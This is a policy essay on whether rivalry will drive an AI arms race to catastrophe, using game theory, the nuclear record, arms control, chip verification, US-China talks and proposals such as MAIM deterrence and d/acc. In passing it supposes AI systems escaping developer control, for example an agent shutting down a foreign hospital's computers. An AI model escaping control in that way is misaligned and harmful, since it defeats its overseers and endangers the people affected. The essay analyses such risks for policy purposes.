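A society can wait for the harm and then pass a law only if it can recover from the trap. Otherwise it would have to act on a forecast, while the people who profit from the race can still point out that nothing has gone wrong. This part of Schmachtenberger's argument is strong, and it holds even if disaster is far from certain.

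### Must exponential harm destroy a finite world?

Schmachtenberger also makes a much stronger claim in *How Not to Go Extinct*, that people will either "figure out anti-rivalry" or go extinct. He reasons that harm cannot keep growing exponentially in a finite world, and the arithmetic is right. If yearly harm starts at a thousandth of what the world can absorb and doubles every ten years, it reaches the limit in about a century.

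But his argument that growing power leads to ruin depends on two unstated premises, that harm grows as fast as power and that nothing corrects the harm in time. Both can be false. Between 1970 and 2020, the American economy more than tripled while the country's emissions of sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain, fell by about 90 per cent. Better technology made the reduction possible, and a government with the power to enforce its laws made companies use it.

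Schmachtenberger expects harm to keep pace because breaking things is easier than building them, and because an invention that solves a narrow problem often causes wider ones, as the combustion engine did. He also says that checking a technology for every long-term side effect is "NP hard", a term for problems that no known method solves quickly in all large cases, but he gave no proof. Engineers don't have to foresee every side effect if they can notice the harm and reverse it, so his point matters most for harm that nobody can reverse.

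The claim can also be put in terms of hazard, the chance of disaster per unit of time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses the standard formula, in which the chance of surviving a period is *e*^(−*H*) and *H* is the hazard added up over that period. If the hazard starts at 1 per cent a year, the formula gives these results:

| What happens to the hazard | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving forever |
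|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 20 years | 0.01 per cent | 0 |
| Rises by 0.01 percentage points a year | 22 per cent | 0 |
| Stays the same | 37 per cent | 0 |
| Halves every 50 years | 58 per cent | 49 per cent |
| Halves every 20 years | 76 per cent | 75 per cent |

Exponential growth in the hazard makes disaster likely soon, but even a constant hazard makes it certain eventually. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers two milder cases where the economy grows exponentially but the hazard rises only linearly or levels off below a maximum. Disaster is still certain eventually in both, because the total hazard over time grows without limit. There is a lasting chance of survival only if the hazard falls fast enough to keep that total finite.

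In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) explain how new technology could lower the risk of catastrophe. It supplies remedies, and it makes people richer and so willing to pay more for safety. If dangerous technology already exists, halting development is also unsafe, because each year brings another chance of disaster. In a 2024 version of the paper, they describe risk that first rises with wealth and then falls. In an earlier version by Aschenbrenner alone, people may be unable to avert an eventual catastrophe if the danger grows steeply with the size of the economy and research brings rapidly diminishing returns.

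The hopeful result depends on a planner who sets good policy by weighing safety against consumption for society as a whole. Rivals in a multipolar trap have no such planner, and each ignores part of the danger it creates. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore do not show that a race will turn out well, though they do show that growing power can lower the hazard as well as raise it. Schmachtenberger's outline calls catastrophes "inevitable" as long as their underlying causes remain, but without the two missing premises, rivalry and growing power make catastrophe a risk, not a certainty.

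### Three effects of greater power

Greater power per person can make the outcome worse, increase the number of parties who have to hold back, and put some of them beyond the reach of the law. Each of these effects can occur without the others, and some work against others.

A worse outcome gives everyone who would suffer from it a reason to hold back, but restraint gets harder as the number of parties grows. One reason is that a tiny chance per person adds up, as in Sotos's calculation. Another is that it becomes harder to punish only the party that cheated. When two states have agreed to hold back, each can respond if the other cheats. Among 100 armed groups, nobody may know which one cheated, and if the other 99 respond by racing, they punish each other as well as the cheater.

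The law stops restraining a party that can threaten retaliation the government cannot bear. Suppose that stopping a group from building a forbidden weapon is worth 10 to a government, and that the group's retaliation would do 1,000 of harm in the same units. The government is better off leaving the group alone if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 1 per cent. The group can therefore get its way even if the government thinks it probably won't carry out the threat.

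This is a game of chicken. *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) points out that refusing to play amounts to giving way, so the government cannot stay out of it. The group's best move is to make its threat automatic. Schmachtenberger gives the example of a person whose pandemic weapon is wired to a dead man's switch, which sets it off if the owner dies. He says no law could be enforced against such a person.

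He is probably right about a group that already has the weapon and has convinced the government of it. But the group has to do both without being caught, and a government that foresees the problem has a strong reason to raid it early. Giving way once also encourages other groups to try, so a government may refuse even when refusing looks too dangerous. No terrorist group is known to have acquired a nuclear weapon, so nobody has tested this in a nuclear standoff.

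Nobody has disarmed a nuclear-armed state by force. North Korea has kept its weapons through two decades of United Nations sanctions. But South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union. Changed circumstances, money and promises of security persuaded these states to disarm when no authority could have forced them to. Russia's later invasion of Ukraine will make such promises harder to believe.

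### Rivals who meet again

A payoff table for a single encounter treats the rival's choice as fixed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that when one state races, its opponents become more likely to race too. A model of repeated play captures this because each party can respond to the other's earlier choices.

In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, a party gets 5 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. Suppose the two parties play it repeatedly, and each threatens to race forever if the other ever races. A party that breaks the truce gains 2 at once, since it gets 5 instead of 3, but it loses 2 in every later round, since it gets 1 instead of 3.

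Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much weight the party gives the next round relative to this one. The weight is lower if the party is impatient or thinks the contest may soon end. Holding back is worthwhile if the weight is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. A government that cares about next year at least half as much as this year can therefore keep the truce without an outside authority to enforce it.

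Slow detection makes the truce harder to keep. If cheating stays hidden for three rounds, the cheater collects 5 in each, and the weight has to be at least 0.79. If it stays hidden for ten, the weight has to be at least 0.93.

A permanent victory undermines cooperation more. If one successful dash wins 5 in every later round, the other side can't punish it, and no amount of patience is enough to prevent cheating. With a 25% chance that a dash wins for good, the weight a party must place on the future to keep cooperating rises from 0.5 to 0.67. With a 50% chance it reaches 1, so even a party that cared about the future almost as much as the present would cheat.

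Greater power undermines this kind of restraint if it lets one side win for good. But Schmachtenberger thinks no invention gives a lasting lead, which would make a permanent win less likely. If he is right, a side that cheats can expect to face an equal rival again before long, so the threat of a renewed race should worry it. People who expect the first superintelligence to bring permanent supremacy have a better reason than he does to think that promises will fail.

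### When a mutual race is a disaster

If the payoff when both sides race falls from 1 to −10, the game becomes chicken, and racing is no longer the best reply to a rival who races.

This weakens the threat that kept the truce. If a party threatens to race forever once its rival cheats, following through would mean choosing −10 in every round when it could have 0, so the rival may not believe it. Fudenberg and Koh found a similar limit in their model of pacing, where firms can rely on this threat as long as the hazard never gets too high.

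A different threat can still sustain the truce. Both sides might expect a cheater to race once, then hold back while the other races alone in every later round. The cheater would get 5 once and 0 from then on, so the truce holds if the weight on the next round is at least 0.4. But this works only if the cheater accepts its punishment, and it has just shown that it is willing to race. If it keeps racing and the other side carries out the threat, both get −10.

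Fudenberg and Koh also describe a protection that doesn't depend on threats. A disaster would end both firms' profits, so a firm that pauses can rely to some extent on its rival's wish to survive. Under certain conditions, this limits how much danger the two firms can face by any date, in any equilibrium.

Mistakes become much more harmful. If a false report makes both sides race for one round, each loses 2 in the prisoner's dilemma and 13 in chicken. If they can't recover from the damage, they also lose the payoffs from every later round. A truce between very powerful rivals may therefore be more dangerous even if it breaks down less often.

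### Higher stakes do not always make a race likelier

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, works out how the level of danger changes the choice to start an AI that designs its own successors. Starting one brings a player a benefit of 1 and causes both players an expected loss of *r*. The result depends on whether a second such AI doubles the loss or adds nothing to it. By his formulas, the possibilities are:

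| Expected loss *r* | A second AI doubles the loss | A second AI adds no loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Both start, and both gain | Both start, and both gain |
| 0.75 | Prisoner's dilemma | Both start, and both gain |
| 1.5 | Each holds back whatever the other does | Stag hunt |

When the losses from each project add up, raising the danger creates the trap at first, but raising it further removes the trap. When the losses don't add up, a player who expects the other to start a project gains by starting one too, however large *r* is, because holding back would not prevent the disaster.

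Conitzer finds it slightly crazy that two players would end up in the bad outcome of the stag hunt, and he tells a story to explain how it could happen. Two neighbours share a house that may be extremely flammable. They have always lit tiny candles, which did no harm. One day the shops sell only very large candles, and both neighbours light them because each expects the other to go on as before. Developers who have raced safely for years with weaker systems could likewise keep racing out of habit after the danger has grown.

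Watching each other can help rivals stop. Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), models two firms that advance at a steady speed until each decides to stop for good. Only advancing the frontier creates danger, so firms that have stopped are safe and keep their profits. Suppose another month of work would raise all of a firm's later profits by 3 per cent but carry a 4 per cent risk of ending them. The firm would rather stop, provided its rival stops too.

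If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the drawbacks of further progress outweigh the benefits. The first to stop knows that its rival will see this and then prefer to stop too. If this news travels slowly enough, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. Disaster is also certain if each firm thinks the other is too likely to be the sort that never stops. Faster news doesn't always help, because when trust is moderate it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

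The heads of two leading companies have described preferences like these. When asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. It is easy to say such things without acting on them, though they are what one would expect to hear in a stag hunt.

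Greater power also makes the prize bigger. In Conitzer's game, doubling both the benefit and the loss changes nothing, because only the ratio between them matters. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. A race becomes less likely only if the danger grows faster than the prize, the rivals can see the danger, and none of them expects to escape it.

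Schmachtenberger tends to expect growing power to make disasters both worse and more frequent. The models support the claim that disasters will be worse. The claim that they will be more frequent holds where power brings in more parties, makes their actions harder to see or makes a permanent victory possible. Where a few rivals can see that they face the same danger, greater power may make them more careful.

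### The nuclear record

Nuclear weapons are the best real-world test because they had two of the three effects. They made the worst outcome far worse and made their owners impossible to coerce, but few countries acquired them. Nobody has used one in war since August 1945, despite an intense arms race and several crises between nuclear-armed countries.

The 81 years without nuclear war rule out a very high annual risk, but the risk could still be high enough to worry about. If the chance of nuclear war had been 5 per cent every year, the probability of avoiding one for 81 years would have been less than 2 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, it would have been about 44 per cent. A risk of 1 per cent a year means a 63 per cent chance of nuclear war within a century. The record is also slightly biased, because if a war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to observe it.

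Several incidents suggest that the risk was not negligible:

- On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped signalling charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some later accounts, the captain wanted to fire and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.
- On 9 November 1979, American command centres saw a massive Soviet attack on their screens because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the radars and satellites, which showed no missiles.
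- On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile, and President Yeltsin's aides activated the case he would have used to order a launch.

In each of these incidents somebody checked before acting, which can be read as proof that the safeguards worked. But people had minutes or hours to check, and AI weapons could shorten that time. Nobody knows how close any of the incidents came to war, so we cannot use them to tell whether the yearly risk was nearer to 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent.

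The small number of owners explains part of the record. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. With nine owners, there are 36 pairs that could go to war, and with 25 there would be 300. Nuclear weapons stayed in few hands largely because the material for them is hard to make, and software has no such barrier.

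A threat to retaliate works only against an attacker the victim can identify. Early-warning systems can usually detect where a missile was launched within minutes, but after the WannaCry and NotPetya cyberattacks of 2017, the American government took seven to eight months to name the countries it held responsible. Such long delays make retaliation less certain, which weakens deterrence.

But fear of retaliation cannot be the whole explanation. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, nor Britain against Argentina, nor the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, though none of their opponents had any. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes much of this restraint to a taboo, a shared belief that using them is unthinkable. If she is right, moral rules can restrain even a state that nobody can force to obey them. But there is no such taboo against AI weapons, which armies already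 use.

During the Cold War, the danger of nuclear war stopped leaders from firing their warheads but not from racing to build more. By the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000, far more than deterrence required. The world could survive this buildup because a warhead does little harm while it sits in a silo. An AI system that can attack computer networks or escape control may be dangerous as soon as its developers build and run it. A race to build such systems could therefore cause a catastrophe even if every government were determined never to use them as weapons.

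## What could stop the race, and at what cost

The argument fails if people can make any one of its four premises false. Treaties and laws are attempts to make premise 2 false, which says that no authority can enforce a ban on the harmful move against all the rivals. Threats can weaken premise 1 by making the move too risky to copy. Better defences weaken premise 4 by letting people survive and repair more damage. Surveillance could weaken premise 3 by keeping dangerous power away from most people, even if technology makes it available.

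### Arms control with and without inspectors

Rivals can keep an arms agreement without a higher authority to enforce it if each can detect the other's cheating in time to respond. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on this to limit nuclear missiles. In their 1972 agreements, each promised not to interfere with the satellites the other used to count launchers. In 1987 they banned a whole class of ground-launched missiles, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them while the other side's inspectors watched. The 2010 New START treaty let the United States and Russia each make up to 18 inspections a year. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads to roughly 12,000, although the end of the Cold War probably contributed more to this than inspections did.

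Inspectors can expose cheating but can't stop it. The United States left the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a missile the treaty banned. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and that treaty expired in February 2026.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which also dates from 1972, has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug maker. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme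 only after one of its scientists defected in 1989.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were also running a secret biological weapons programme. The United States had ended its programme in 1969. Inspections might have corrected his belief as well as exposing the Soviet programme.

But the two cases differ in more than whether they had inspectors. Governments accepted an unverified ban on biological weapons partly because most of them saw little military use for them. Biology is also harder to inspect, since the same equipment can make vaccines and weapons. The United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) think this kind of problem explains why arms control is rare, since an inspection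 thorough enough to catch a cheat may also show the inspector where to attack.

### What inspectors could check in AI

Computing hardware is the part of AI most like a missile, because inspectors can find it and count it. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, and satellites can find the largest data centres because they use as much electricity as a city. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way to check what the chips are doing once inspectors have counted them. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, and the developer would keep records of every large training run. Inspectors would then check whether the snapshots on a random sample of chips matched the records.

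The sample could be small. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 1 per cent of them for a forbidden training run. A random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those chips. But sampling can't find chips that the country never declared. American export controls may make this problem worse. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the chips it may still buy while it tried to build its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The United States has some chance of tracing chips that American firms sell, but it would need China's consent to count those made in Chinese factories.

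A limit on large training runs also becomes less useful as developers learn to get the same results with less computing power. If the amount needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 3,700 in three years. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors would have to visit more and more ordinary businesses.

Deployed weapons are even harder to check. A drone that waits for a person's approval can look the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can quickly remove the need for approval. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that armies keep a sealed record of every attack, which inspectors could later ask to see. Such a record might prove that an operator pressed a button, but not that the operator had time to think. Inspectors could therefore limit the building of very large AI systems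 more reliably than they could control how armies use the systems they already have.

### The talks in Geneva

For more than a decade, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The laser ban is an encouraging precedent because states agreed to it in 1995, before armies depended on such weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, so an army that uses them must still distinguish civilians from combatants. The talks are about adding specific bans and restrictions.

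American and Russian opposition put agreement on autonomous weapons in doubt at talks in September (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). Before the convention's review conference in November, government experts agreed on what an accord might contain, but not on whether it would be binding. In October, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations, and Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year.

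The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker result. Members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A proposal by Brazil, Austria and five other countries to start formal negotiations failed. The experts will now draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, therefore said a binding treaty was still possible, in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrictions on the rest.

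The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a proposed limit on AI weapons, including the states that are building them. The United States, Russia and Israel all opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

Supporters of a ban could write their own treaty elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in 1997. More than 160 states joined that treaty, and the legal trade in such mines almost ended. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and in 2025 five members that border Russia gave notice that they would leave, citing the Russian threat. We would expect this from Premise 1, since a state gives up a restraint when a dangerous neighbour doesn't share it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might make them disreputable, but it would not bind the leading military powers.

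### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence". The two governments held a first round of talks in September and set the next for 27 November, the Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. In November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

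A US-China channel for reporting AI incidents could keep an accident from starting a conflict. If an American company's AI agent escaped and shut down a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing might mistake it for an attack. But a government can't report an incident it doesn't know about. Paul Triolo, a consultant interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both countries would first have to make companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. Even a good channel would not slow the race, just as the hotline Washington and Moscow installed in 1963 did not stop them from building more missiles.

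Presidents Trump and Xi went further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, if Bessent's account is right. He said they agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's foreign ministry said AI should remain under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, as the Czech outlet Centrum.cz reported in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

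Centrum.cz raises the question of whether an agreement would require a person to approve each attack or only the operation as a whole. If approving the operation is enough, an army could comply while launching 10,000 drones that choose their own targets.

Other policies can undo any trust such a promise builds. The United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

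### Binding rules for companies

Premise 2 is false within a single country if the government can compel the companies under it, though it may choose not to. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan explains that it commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits, including internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, and in Gan's model it would not slow the race.

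California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the European Union's AI Act both have penalties. The European fines for developers of general-purpose models became enforceable in August 2026. For the most advanced models, the three sets of rules compare as follows:

| | White House Accord | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Internal controls and outside audits | Publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents | Assess and reduce severe risks, secure the model and report serious incidents |
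| Largest fine | None | $1 million per violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher |
| Limit on speed | None | None | None |

A fine deters a company only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. If breaking a rule brings a lead worth $500 million and the authorities discover half of all violations, the fine has to exceed $1 billion. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could face a fine of $1.5 billion in Europe, but only $1 million for one violation in California. Neither the European nor the Californian law would do much about AI weapons, and the European one exempts systems that serve only military purposes.

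Regulators can restrain a fiercely competitive industry. In aviation, no manufacturer may sell an airliner until the authorities certify it. But that system failed with the 737 MAX, which Boeing developed in a hurry to answer a new Airbus. American regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety checking, and two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Auditors whom AI companies choose and pay might come under similar pressure. Regulators could ground the 737 MAX after it crashed, but a rule against catastrophic AI has to prevent the first catastrophe.

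Strict rules can delay useful products and protect large companies from newcomers. They may also reduce a country's lead, so governments that think they are racing are reluctant to pass them. Domestic rules are therefore weak partly because states lack shared ones, and Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

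A state has little reason to race if it expects its rivals to destroy whatever it builds. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that states are already in this position, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Katzke and Futerman feared an attack on a nearly finished project, but this proposal relies on the threat of such an attack to keep the peace. A state might begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres.

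Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest several ways to make the threat less dangerous. Governments could state in advance how they would respond to particular acts, build data centres far from cities, and let each other inspect their projects. One advantage of the proposal is that it requires no authority over the rivals and little trust between them.

Sabotage and bombing have a mixed record against nuclear programmes. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran kept enriching uranium. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret weapons programme.

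MAIM also resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. A country knows when it has suffered a nuclear attack and can retaliate afterwards, but under MAIM a state must act before its rival succeeds. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold (2025) doubts that states could judge well when a rival is close to succeeding. They can see data centres being built, but may miss a new method that makes existing computers far more capable.

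Even good spies would raise many false alarms if real attempts at dominance were rare. Suppose that 5 per cent of a rival's large AI projects are such attempts, and spies raise the alarm for 90 per cent of these and for 10 per cent of harmless projects. Only about a third of the alarms would be real. A state that attacked after every alarm would usually hit a harmless project, and would still miss one real attempt in ten.

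Escalation is the other main objection. Bombing a data centre in China or the United States means attacking a nuclear power on its own territory, so a government may not believe its rival would dare. A threat of milder sabotage is easier to believe, but the sabotage may only cause a delay, during which the victim can spread out its computers or move them underground. The next attack would have to be larger. States that rely on this threat also need powerful cyber weapons, so they have a new reason to race for them.

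MAIM could still discourage a government from pursuing a very large, visible project. It does not protect against small groups, or against a developer that loses control of its AI before foreign spies notice. Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, wrote in November 2026 that he found it "hard to imagine" people keeping control of AI a thousand times smarter than themselves.

### Building better defences

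Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he called this "d/acc", for defensive or decentralised acceleration. His examples include cleaner indoor air, early detection of epidemics, software much harder to break into, and tools that help people judge disputed claims. He prefers defences that work without a powerful central authority, because he fears tyranny as well as catastrophe.

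If defences improve fast enough, harm no longer grows with power, and premise 4 fails. Rivals don't have to agree on anything before they build defences. A country that filters the air in its schools is safer whatever its neighbours do, and threatens nobody.

Even enemies can cooperate on this kind of defence. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the vaccination campaign that eradicated smallpox by 1980. But most countries then stopped vaccinating, which left people more vulnerable to a deliberate release. According to Alibek, the Soviet programme went on to produce smallpox as a weapon.

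Many defensive tools, such as programs that find software flaws, also help attackers. A defence can even encourage an attack, because a state with a missile shield has less to fear from retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore limited their missile defences by treaty in 1972. The United States withdrew in 2002, and in 2018 President Putin presented new Russian nuclear weapons as a response.

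Air filters and secure software are better candidates for Buterin's proposal because they protect people without giving anyone much new power to attack, but they are hard to fund. Software companies, like the AI supplier in Tsoy's model, get only part of the benefit of safer products, so they may spend too little on safety unless governments contribute or set standards.

Defences may also arrive too late. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would keep running only if three international bodies signed an approval every week, and the approval would cover all the chips or none, so that no country could exempt itself. This might give people more time to develop defences, but every country that makes such chips would need to agree,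 and the plan would create some of the central power that Buterin hoped to avoid.

### Policing everyone

Bostrom sees two general ways to make a vulnerable world safe. One is preventive policing good enough to stop almost any person or small group from carrying out a forbidden act. The other is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when their vital interests conflict. Policing would be essential if anyone could build a nuclear bomb at home, but it would do little about a dangerous arms race between governments, because governments control the police.

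Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show how far policing might have to go. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI screens the recordings, and officers look into anything suspicious. He presents this as an extreme case and does not call for building it now. In a passage that Torres quotes in Nautilus, he points out that cheaper cameras and better AI may soon make it affordable.

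Such a system would watch mostly innocent people. If one person in a million is dangerous, a world of 8 billion people has 8,000 dangerous people. A system that caught 99 per cent of them and wrongly flagged one innocent person in 1,000 would flag about 8 million innocent people, or roughly 1,000 for every dangerous person it caught.

A worse danger is that rulers would use the system to stay in power. Torres reports that Bostrom is well aware of this, and of the danger that hackers would use the recordings for blackmail, but Torres thinks the system might still be better than one global catastrophe after another. If Ćirković is right that repression creates people who want destruction, surveillance could also defeat itself. If it prevented nine out of ten attacks but made ten times as many people attempt one, just as many attacks would succeed, and everyone would have lost their privacy.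 Ćirković would rather work against totalitarian movements and help the people they have radicalised.

A world government might stop the race, but it could also do irreversible harm of its own. Bryan Caplan's *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) argues that foreign rivals help bring totalitarian governments down, partly because people can see that life is better elsewhere. A tyranny that ruled the whole world would have no such rivals and might last for a very long time.

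Governments came closest to trying global control in 1946, when the United States proposed the Baruch Plan. An international authority would take charge of dangerous nuclear work everywhere, and no country could veto punishments for violations. The Americans would give up their bombs only after the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted them to disarm first, and the plan failed. States need such an authority because they don't trust each other, but that distrust also makes it hard to create, because they disagree about who should give up power first.

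Some controls are much less intrusive than watching everyone. Governments guard plutonium and license explosives, and they could require companies to check who uses the most dangerous AI models. These controls work only while an attacker needs a scarce material or a company's permission. Once people can run an equally capable model on their own computers, it becomes harder to avoid choosing between more risk and more surveillance.

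### Can reform do the work?

Schmachtenberger wants to avoid oppressive control as well as catastrophe. In later talks he described them as two "attractors", outcomes civilization is drifting towards, and called for a "third attractor" that avoids both. On The Jim Rutt Show he predicted that China's surveillance strategy would eventually fail, because tight control stifles the innovation a country needs to keep up. Chinese AI has stayed fairly close to American AI so far, which is some evidence against him. His reasoning would also be less reassuring under a world government, which would have no competitors.

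He thinks ordinary remedies are too narrow, and told Rutt that preventing one particular disaster gains little time before another becomes possible. He therefore wants to remove the reason to compete, so that everyone gains when others do well. People would share many of the things they now own, as shoppers share supermarket trolleys, which they don't mind doing because there are enough for the busiest hour. By his estimate, a shared transport system would need about a twentieth of today's vehicles. People would live in groups small enough to notice when someone was becoming dangerous, and would look after that person.

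Schmachtenberger proposes that a fairly small number of people start a society in which nobody has a reason to hide information. He expects this openness to help them solve problems better than outsiders do. Other countries would then come to depend on their inventions, leave them in peace and eventually copy their way of life. He claims that nobody could turn this kind of cooperation into a weapon, because adopting it changes what people want.

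That claim is hard to accept, because armies already combine close cooperation among their own members with violence towards others, and a hostile state could use the new society's inventions without adopting its values. Schmachtenberger told Rutt that warlike cultures had slaughtered more peaceful ones. Rutt liked the proposal but pressed him on how to achieve it. Rutt and some friends had started a project with similar aims, called Game B, which failed because they could not see a believable path from the present system.

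Rutt replied that a government could change the incentives without abolishing competition, though he was speaking as a "cheerful skeptic" and said he might not really believe it. He suggested replacing many detailed rules with about a dozen powerful measures, including a carbon tax that starts at $50 a ton and rises by $10 a year to $200, and a 200 per cent tax on advertising. A constitutional amendment might be needed to stop money from controlling politics. He also cited the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that protect shared resources by themselves. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to graze more cows on the common pasture than they could feed through the winter.

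Events since 2019 partly support both men. The European Union began charging for the carbon in certain imports in January 2026, much as Rutt had proposed, and several of its trading partners have introduced or extended their own carbon prices. But Canada abolished its consumer carbon charge in 2025 after it became unpopular with voters, the kind of pressure Schmachtenberger had predicted.

A government could put a price on dangerous AI in the same way. If releasing a model carried a one-in-1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of harm to others, a charge of $10 billion would make the developer take that harm into account. The government would have to collect the charge in advance, because no company could pay $10 trillion afterwards. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) suggests that courts instead award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. Both methods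 depend on risk estimates, which differ enormously between experts, and neither would cover a foreign government's weapons programme. Törbel's rule worked because the villagers could count each other's cows, and states must likewise be able to inspect each other's weapons programmes for a rule between them to work.

Schmachtenberger is right that taxes and democratic reform can't bind a state that refuses them. His claim that only an end to rivalry can stop the race is much harder to defend, because the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed thousands of missiles while still rivals. His point about how long negotiations take is stronger, because the two governments began talks on limiting nuclear missiles in 1969 and did not ban a whole class of them until 1987. Negotiators on AI may need new terms every few years.
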